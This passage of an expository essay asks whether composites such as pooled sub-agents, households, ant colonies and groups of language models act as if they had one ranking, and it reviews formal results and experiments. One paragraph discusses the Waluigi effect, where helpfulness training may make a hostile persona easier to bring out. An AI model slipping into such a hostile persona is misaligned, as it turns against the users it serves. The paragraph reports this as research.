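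If there are only two outcomes, even the logarithmic pool can't benefit every part. Suppose the flatmates can only make pasta or curry, and Joan would make pasta 90 per cent of the time and Peter 60 per cent. The pool makes pasta about 79 per cent of the time, so Peter gains and Joan loses. If they had different favourites, both would lose. Lee and colleagues prove for two parts that the pool can't benefit both. The result holds for any number of parts, because the pool's probability always lies between the parts' highest and lowest, so at least one part gets its favourite less often than it would alone.

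Lee and colleagues show that, with three or more outcomes, any number of parts can all gain, however the weight is divided, as long as no part has all of it. Their construction resembles the flatmates' dinners. Every part strongly favours one shared outcome and has a second choice that the others nearly rule out.

But some parts are incompatible. If Joan made curry 90 per cent of the time and Peter made fish 90 per cent of the time, and each split the rest evenly between the other two dishes, both would lose under any weights.

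A part can also gain while a smaller part inside it loses. Suppose Joan is an equal pool of two sub-agents. One would make curry about 70 per cent of the time and pasta 30 per cent, and the other would make pasta about 97 per cent of the time. When Joan pools with Peter, her expected utility rises from −0.507 to −0.361, but the curry lover's falls from −0.618 to −1.287. So the model can describe some of the conflicts between levels that interested Kulveit. But we can't use it to determine whether Joan really contains a curry lover, because Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that rules nothing out is the pool of many different sets of parts.

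### Are the probabilities wants?

These results depend on treating the probability an agent gives an outcome as a measure of how much it wants that outcome. Lee and colleagues defend this by noting that training rewards a language model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next. They therefore take log-probability as the utility that the model implicitly maximises.

However, that reward measures how well a model predicts. A model that has read many crime novels should expect the murderer to lie to the detective, but that doesn't mean it wants the murderer to go unpunished. People also often expect things they don't want.

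The result about two outcomes also depends on treating probabilities as wants. Before Lee and colleagues do this, they let each agent's beliefs and wants differ, and prove that every part can then gain from a logarithmic pool, even with two outcomes. Suppose Ruth wants sun tomorrow but is 90 per cent sure of rain, while Tom wants rain but is 90 per cent sure of sun. Pooling their beliefs with equal weights gives sun and rain a 50 per cent chance each. If each of them values the weather they want at 1 and the other at 0, both of their expected utilities rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

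Pooling their forecasts makes both more optimistic, but it doesn't affect the weather, so neither is better off. They seem better off because the measure uses the pool's distribution to calculate what they can expect after joining. If the distributions are forecasts, each part should judge the pool by its own beliefs, and it would then always expect the pool's forecast to score worse than its own. For instance, if we read the table as Joan's and Peter's forecasts of what a restaurant will serve, Joan expects a log score of −0.507 from her own forecast and −0.842 from the logarithmic pool.

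The welfare gap makes more sense if a distribution describes what an agent will bring about. When the flatmates cook together, they will eat pasta 96.6 per cent of the time. But on this reading, Joan was not doing what was best for her when she cooked alone. Pasta has the highest utility for her, so she would do best to make it every night, which would give her a utility of −0.223.

Even a small change in that direction would help her more than Peter does. If she squared her own probabilities and rescaled them, she would make pasta about 94 per cent of the time and have an expected utility of −0.304, compared with −0.361 in the pool. Squaring her probabilities only doubles the gaps between her utilities, so Joan would still rank every lottery over dinners the same way, but she would act on her preferences more reliably. The flatmates therefore gain from pooling because it makes them more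 decisive, which each of them could become alone.

This also shows that the model's utilities, unlike von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, do not have an arbitrary unit. Doubling an agent's utilities produces a different agent, with more influence on the pool. In effect, the model compares the parts' utilities by how consistently each part pursues its favourite.

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make a hostile persona easier to bring out. They treat personas as parts of a pool. They prove that if a developer increases the weight of a benevolent part enough, while keeping the pool's distribution close to what it was, then either some opposing part must gain weight or some similar part must lose it.

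Most of this follows from the requirement that the pool hardly changes. If one part pushes harder and the overall behaviour stays nearly the same, something else must counteract it. Developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behaviour to change, and the more they let it change, the less the theorem applies. Lee and colleagues also caution that the parts in their proofs may not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real model.

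### Predicting the whole as one agent

Another approach is to look only at what the group does, regardless of whether its parts gain. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, call a group one agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal. This is a formal version of Dennett's test. It is less demanding than List and Pettit's account of group agency because it doesn't require the group to have any particular kind of internal state.

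The predictions must remain correct when someone intervenes, for example by changing what an action leads to or what a member wants. To check this, Jørgensen and colleagues use two causal models, a detailed one of the parts and a simpler one in which the group is a single agent. They specify how to translate interventions and outcomes from the detailed model into the simpler one. We can intervene in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and work out the outcome in the simpler model. If both routes always give the same outcome, the simpler model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one.

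Almost anything could count as an agent if we were free to choose its goal. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes acts rationally whatever it does, so we could count even a rock as an agent by ascribing that indifference to it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change elsewhere in the system would make it adopt a different policy.

Their main example is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, which has two parts. The critic tries to predict the reward from each action, and the actor tries to choose the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the left button gives a reward 30 per cent of the time and the right button 60 per cent. The critic learns these figures and the actor presses right. If someone then rewires the left button to give a reward 80 per cent of the time, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches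 to left.

The critic only wants accurate predictions and the actor only wants high ones, so neither is trying to get the reward. Yet a model of one agent that wants the reward correctly predicts both choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is a valid abstraction of the two parts. This solves a puzzle from earlier work. A standard test for incentives suggests that neither part has a reason to influence the state of the world that determines the reward, although the pair plainly acts to influence it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the pair could be viewed as one agent, but didn't explain what would justify this.

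The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are perfectly accurate. If the critic overrated the left button, the actor would press it even when the right button gave more reward, and we could no longer predict what the pair would choose by assuming that it wanted the reward.

Sharing a goal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for parts to form one agent. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 for each. But if the two agents have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. If each assumed that the other would respond optimally to its choice, both would choose 1 and so count as one agent.

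### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't form a non-trivial agent. Suppose each room in a building has a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature falls below 18 degrees. Together, the thermostats don't form an agent that wants the building to be warm. If an electrician mistakenly connected them to the air conditioning, they would keep switching it on in cold weather and make the rooms colder, whereas an agent that wanted warmth and knew about the mistake would change its policy.

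The theorem covers any group whose parts follow fixed rules. The parts can respond to what they observe, as thermostats do, but their rules never change in response to changes elsewhere in the system. No valid abstraction can turn such a group into a non-trivial agent if the abstraction meets two conditions. Every intervention in the simpler model must correspond to a possible intervention in the detailed one, and the simpler model must keep all the information the parts respond to.

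The second condition matters when, for example, the thermostats heat gently if a room is cold and strongly if it is freezing, but both temperatures count as "cold" in the simpler model. In a harsher winter, more of the cold days would be freezing, so the building would seem to have changed its policy and to respond more strongly to cold, although every thermostat was following the same rule as before.

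The theorem lets us rule out collective agency without examining every possible goal, but it doesn't apply to parts that adapt, such as the actor and the critic. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first result and hope for a fuller theory of when collective agents emerge.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also used a simulation to measure how closely different voting rules make a country resemble one agent. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total each vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

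aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. Everyone gains from some local pollution, but the gains diminish and eventually reverse, and everyone suffers from the world total. An intervention, such as a tax or a publicity campaign, lowers a by different amounts for different citizens.

In the simpler model, each country is one agent whose utility has the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a new value of A/B for each country. They then used these utilities to predict how much each country would pollute after each of 500 interventions that the network hadn't seen. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention. The errors in the table are added up across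 the five countries and averaged over the interventions.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictatorship | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their utilities and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total. Payments between citizens remove any incentive to lie. The country is then exactly one agent of the assumed form, because the citizens' formulas add up to a formula of that form, where A is the sum of their a's, B the sum of their b's and D the sum of their d's. The mechanism in effect maximizes Harsanyi's sum with equal weights, so the simulation couldn't have shown that the country wasn't an agent. The remaining error comes from fitting the model.

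Median voting is not guaranteed to maximise a utility of this form. Each citizen has a favourite level of pollution, given what other countries do, and the country adopts the median of these levels. The median citizen may change when preferences or other countries' pollution change. Even so, treating the countries as agents removed almost nine tenths of the baseline error.

But the assumed form makes this success less impressive than it looks. For any values of B and D, a country that pollutes q when the world total is Q is maximising its utility if A/B equals 2(q + QD/B), so the model can reproduce any set of pollution levels by setting each country's A/B to that value. The network also receives the interventions on all 1,000 citizens as input when it sets each country's A/B. It can therefore succeed under any voting rule whose results it can learn to predict, whether or not the countries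 respond to each other as agents would.

A harder test would make each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. If preferences changed abroad, the model would have to predict the country's response from an unchanged utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues do part of this when they estimate D/B, which measures how strongly a country cuts its own pollution as the world total rises. They change only the preferences of citizens in other countries and observe how the country responds. But the errors they report come from interventions on every country at once, so those errors don't show how well the model would do on the harder test.

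Random dictatorship fails for a different reason. In each country, a randomly chosen citizen decides how much to pollute, and the model has to make its prediction without knowing who that is. The baseline does badly too, with an error almost four times as large as under the other two rules. The model's error is slightly larger than the baseline's, probably because the network learned accidental patterns from the random draws in its training data.

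After the draw, though, each country acts exactly like one agent of the assumed form, because its dictator is one. Someone who knew each of the five dictators' preferences could predict every country's pollution perfectly. Under random dictatorship, a country is a different agent after each draw, and we can infer only which agents it might be from its citizens' preferences.

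## Do real composites behave as if they had one ranking?

Jørgensen and colleagues knew how their simulated countries reached decisions because they chose the voting rules. Nobody chose the rule a person uses to weigh looks against money, or the one an ant colony uses to pick a nest, so researchers who study real composites have to start from the choices and ask whether a single ranking would explain them.

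### Choosing a partner

*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) reports an experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

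The three criteria rank the partners in the same pattern as the woman's concerns rank her three jobs, so a student who chose whichever partner ranked higher on most criteria would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

Seventeen students chose in that cycle, and none chose in the opposite one. Of the other 45 students, 21 ranked the partners by intelligence alone, 12 by looks alone, and none by wealth alone. The remaining 12 had some other ordering.

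Carelessness is a poor explanation for the cycles. If a student ranks three partners, a single slip creates a cycle only if it reverses the best and the worst, which should be the easiest pair to tell apart. May concluded that utility theory can't describe many people's economic preferences, even approximately.

But a different rule fits the count just as well. Suppose each student answered each question by a single criterion, picked afresh each time, with a 50 per cent chance of intelligence, 40 per cent of looks and 10 per cent of wealth. X would then beat Y 60 per cent of the time, Y would beat Z 90 per cent of the time, and Z would beat X 50 per cent of the time. The chance of a student giving all three answers is 27 per cent, so about 17 of the 62 students would do so, and about one would give the three opposite answers. In the actual votes, 39 students (63 per cent) chose X over Y,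 57 (92 per cent) chose Y over Z, and 33 (53 per cent) chose Z over X.

On this second account, a student answers each question using a single criterion, which may change from one question to the next, instead of holding a vote among criteria. Each student compared each pair only once, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts. That would require asking the same person the same question many times.

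### Going in circles or changing one's mind

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles in which a bigger prize came with a smaller chance of winning, and repeated each pair 20 times. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time, and reported that some people's preferences formed cycles.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected to Tversky's standard. They imagine an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her student picks two of three meeting places, and she always goes to the nearer one. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times out of three. By Tversky's standard her preferences are cyclic, yet on any given day she ranks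 the three places by distance. The standard in effect takes a majority vote across days, so it runs into Condorcet's paradox.

A better test is to add up the percentages for the three steps in the cycle. An ordering can support at most two of the steps, so if a person always has some ordering, even a changing one, the total can't be more than 200. The academic's total is exactly 200. Someone who chose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and C over A 30 per cent would reach 210, which a changing ordering couldn't explain.

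Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to old data and to their own experiment. They recruited 18 students without screening them and used three sets of five gambles. The first set was a modern version of Tversky's, with prizes from $22.40 to $28. The gambles in the second had equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student chose between every pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles in between to keep them from remembering their last answer.

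| Data | Sets of choices | Over the limit | Over it by more than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies that pooled many people's answers | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Tversky's participants | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| New participants, three sets of gambles each | 54 | 18 | 2 |

The last column uses the usual 5 per cent level, so about five false alarms in 107 would not be surprising. Both violations in the new experiment came from the same student. Tversky had picked his eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of the eight significantly violated even Tversky's own standard. Yet Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later works that still credited him with demonstrating violations of transitivity or of rational choice more generally.

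The first row of the table is the weakest evidence, because pooled results don't show who chose what. May's experiment is among its sources. If all 62 of his students had orderings, they could have supported at most two steps of the cycle each, or 124 in total, but the actual total was 129. An excess that small could easily be chance if the three votes came from separate samples of students. But the same students cast all three votes, and 17 of them gave cyclic answers.

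The other two rows are harder to dismiss, although the test can miss cyclic preferences too. In a simulation of 1,000 patterns that broke the limit, it detected 76.6 per cent. Cyclic preferences can also stay within the limit. If someone has a firm cycle but gives the wrong answer a third of the time, their percentages add up to 200 and they pass.

Michael Birnbaum, another psychologist, published a further objection the same year. The test uses only the overall percentage for each pair and assumes that each answer is independent of the others. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A for the first half of an experiment, then has the opposite cycle for the second half. She chooses each option half the time in every pair, so her percentages add up to only 150, although she never had an ordering. To detect the cycles, an analyst would need to look at which answers occurred together.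 Regenwetter and colleagues defended their approach in a published reply, and had already granted that some mixture of cyclic preferences might fit the same data. They thought their model should stand until someone found a better one, because it used only orderings and still fitted nearly all the data.

Participants in these experiments also had to choose one gamble from every pair. Someone who couldn't rank two gambles might choose arbitrarily, which would look like a changing preference. So the experiments provide very little evidence about whether people's preferences are complete.

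Even setting these objections aside, the results don't show that each person has one ranking, because they also fit a person who has several rankings and switches between them from moment to moment. Such a person is a composite whose parts take turns. The results do count against a composite with a fixed set of parts that holds a majority vote on every question. That composite would follow its cycle every time, so its percentages would add up to 300.

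### One budget, two people

An observer can count the people in a couple, unlike the motives in a student's head. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) used this to examine whether households spend money as if they had one utility function.

The test depends on how purchases respond to prices. Suppose the price of wine rises by a dollar, and a household with one utility function gets just enough extra money to stay as well off as before. It now buys 52 bottles of beer a year instead of 50. If the price of beer then also rises by a dollar, keeping the household as well off will cost about another $52, when it would have cost about $50 before wine became more expensive. Offsetting both rises together therefore costs about $2 more than the sum of offsetting each alone. That total can't depend on which price rose first, so when the price of beer rises by a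 dollar and the household is compensated, it must buy about two more bottles of wine.

Economists call this property symmetry. It holds for every pair of goods if the household maximises one utility function, and economists can check it in spending data without knowing the function.

A couple may break this symmetry between price effects even if both partners are perfectly consistent. Suppose a rise in the price of petrol gives the partner who drives to work less say in what the couple buys, so they buy fewer of the books that partner likes. A rise in the price of books need not have a matching effect on how much petrol they buy.

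Browning and Chiappori assumed only that couples reach an efficient outcome, meaning that no other way of spending the money would be better for one partner and no worse for the other. This still limits what a couple can do. Prices can upset symmetry only by shifting the balance of power between the partners, and any such shift changes their purchases in the same proportions. If moving power towards one partner means three more books and one less bottle of wine, then any shift in power must change book and wine purchases in those proportions, whether the price of petrol, rent or shoes caused it. With only a few goods, almost any departure from symmetry would fit this pattern, so the test needs at least five.

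They used a series of surveys of household spending in Canada. Spending was consistent with symmetry for people who lived alone but not for couples. Couples' spending also depended on which partner the income came from, which it wouldn't if they had one utility function and pooled their income. But their spending was consistent with the efficient bargain.

At any given prices and incomes, these couples spent money as if they were maximising a weighted sum of two utility functions. The weights changed when prices or incomes changed, so an economist would need to know how much each partner earned to describe what the couple wanted. People living alone presumably have conflicting motives too, but the balance among them either doesn't change with prices or changes too little for the surveys to detect.

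Results consistent with efficiency give it only modest support, because a test may fail to reject it for lack of data, and economists have questioned whether these tests would detect an inefficient couple. Several later studies, including some in Mexico and the United States, also favoured efficiency. The best-known evidence against it comes from farms in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives cultivate separate plots. Christopher Udry found that households put much less labour and fertiliser into the wives' plots than into similar plots farmed by the husbands. Spreading the same inputs more evenly would have raised the households' output by about 6 per cent, and the couple could have shared the gain.

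A household that leaves such gains unclaimed is not maximizing any weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo expects this kind of waste in a marriage where each spouse keeps control of some decisions. A wife who gave up part of her land for a share of a larger harvest would have to trust her husband to hand over that share.

### Ant colonies and lone ants

When a colony of acorn ants (genus *Temnothorax*) loses its nest, scouts look for a new one, and the whole colony moves there together. Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether a colony's choice between two nests depends on which other nests are available.

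Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 ant colonies chose between two nests. One had a dark interior, which the ants like, but a wide entrance that is hard to defend. The other had a small entrance but a bright interior. The colonies split roughly evenly. The experimenters then added a decoy, a third nest that resembled one of the first two but was worse, for example one with the same small entrance and an even brighter interior.

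A decoy should make no difference to the choice between the original nests, because it changes nothing about them, and the decoys had no effect on the ant colonies. Decoys often do affect other choosers. Honeybees and hummingbirds choosing between two equally good sources of nectar can start to favour one when a third, inferior source appears, and people make similar mistakes. The committee that counted points had the same weakness, since a losing candidate's application changed which of the other two won.

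Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, then gave the same problem to colonies and to lone ants. The lone ants switched their preference between the two nests depending on whether they had met a decoy, but the colonies didn't. In this case, colonies chose more consistently than individual ants, the opposite of what Condorcet's paradox would suggest.

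The proposed explanation is that most ants in a colony never compare the nests. A scout typically visits one site, then recruits nestmates to it if it is good enough and keeps searching if it is not. Suppose 60 per cent of the scouts who visit either original nest would accept it, but only 10 per cent of those who visit the decoy would accept that. Adding the decoy draws some scouts away from both original nests, but most of them reject it and keep searching, so neither original nest gains an advantage over the other. A lone ant, however, has to inspect every site herself, and comparing a nest with a worse version of it seems to make the better one more attractive to her.

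Two studies support this account. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) built mathematical models in which scouts could only accept a site or keep searching, and found that this was enough to reproduce the behaviour of real colonies. The experiment in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* prevented any ant from comparing the two nests, and the colonies still chose well.

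Decision times point to the same conclusion. If an ant compares nests directly, she should take longer to choose between two similar nests than between two different ones, because the comparison is harder. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, compared this model with one in which the options are assessed separately. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports, in its summary of earlier findings, that lone ants take longer when the nests are similar, while colonies take less time.

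This mechanism might also help colonies avoid cycles. If each nest has its own acceptance rate, the rates can't form a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. In effect, the scouts grade each nest "good enough" or "not good enough", and the colony counts grades instead of comparing rankings. Grades helped the woman with three job offers in the same way, provided that "good" meant the same thing for each of her concerns.

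It is fairly safe to assume that ants in a colony want much the same thing from a nest, though they differ in what they have seen and how easily they are satisfied. The experiments therefore show that a composite can filter out its parts' errors, but not that it can reconcile parts with opposed aims. They also did not test transitivity directly, because a decoy experiment tests only whether a preference between two nests stays the same when a third is added.

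Most evidence about cycles in animals concerns individuals. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites reports of intransitive choices by single wasps looking for food and by honeybee workers choosing among artificial flowers that varied in depth and sweetness. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise the honeybee experiment for testing one particular cycle and ignoring the others the bees might have shown. But when they reanalysed an experiment with 12 gray jays, they found that four birds broke the limit by more than chance would explain, a much higher rate than in any of their human data.

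Ant colonies choose between nests better than lone ants do when it is hard to tell which nest is better, but worse when it is easy. Each ant recruited to a nest can recruit others, and in models of this feedback, merely adding options can change which one a group settles on. Slime moulds, which also decide without central control, do change their preferences among foods when the set of available foods changes.

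A colony's priorities can also shift with experience. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* reports that in a later study by Sasaki and Pratt, 10 of 26 colonies at first chose a nest with a small entrance over one with a dark interior. After more experience choosing nests, 17 did. The colonies behaved as if they had learned to give entrance size more weight, so a ranking inferred from their first choices would not have predicted their later ones.

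### Language models, alone and in groups

Researchers have begun to test single language models with the methods psychologists used on people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a model choosing between two options has some probability of picking each, so inconsistent answers don't show that it lacks an ordering. It may have one ordering and make errors, or have several orderings and use different ones at different times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had models choose between pairs of items from a fixed set, and argues by analogy with Condorcet's paradox that they have several orderings.

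This would make a single model resemble the academic with three classrooms. But the orderings that best predict the model's answers needn't correspond to separate parts inside it, just as the selves in a multi-self model of a person needn't correspond to separate parts of that person.

In other experiments, a language model acts as the aggregation rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models the conflicting preferences of a group of people and asked for a recommendation. The test included 600 profiles on which an additive rule and a rival rule disagreed. When the models were not told which rule to use, GPT's choices in the first experiment matched the additive rule 95.5 per cent of the time, Qwen's 59.2 per cent and Claude's 43.9 per cent. In the second experiment, which used a different kind of preference, the figures were 55.6, 60.9 and 26.9 per cent. A group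 that asks a model to decide is therefore also choosing an aggregation rule, probably without knowing which one.

Groups of language-model agents are the closest case to a household or a colony. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) simulated groups of 24 agents that had to settle on one of two words as a convention. The experimenters first measured how often an agent with no memory of the game picked each word, then recorded which word the group settled on in each of 1,000 runs.

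The groups' choices often differed from their members' individual preferences. Some groups exaggerated a slight preference, and others agreed on the word their members had initially disfavoured. In some cases, agents had no preference between the two words, yet most of their groups settled on the same one. The results varied widely between the four models and between pairs of words. Agents respond to what they remember of earlier rounds, so a few early matches can lead the whole group to one word, much as recruitment can lead an ant colony to one option.

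With only two words, however, a group can't have a cycle. No one seems to have published a measurement yet of whether groups of language-model agents choose transitively among three or more options. In one experiment, two agents negotiated over who should get hospital treatment, and the researchers used Arrow's theorem to explain why no procedure could satisfy every criterion at once. But they measured the fairness of the final allocation, which doesn't show whether the pair had an ordering of the possible allocations.

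Experimenters could test this by running the word game on each pair from a set of three words and recording how often each word won. If A beat B in 80 per cent of runs, B beat C in 80 per cent and C beat A in 80 per cent, the three percentages would add up to 240. That is over the limit of 200, so no changing set of orderings could account for the groups' choices. Experimenters could also check the agents' first picks, made before they had any memory of the game, to see whether the cycle was already present in the members.
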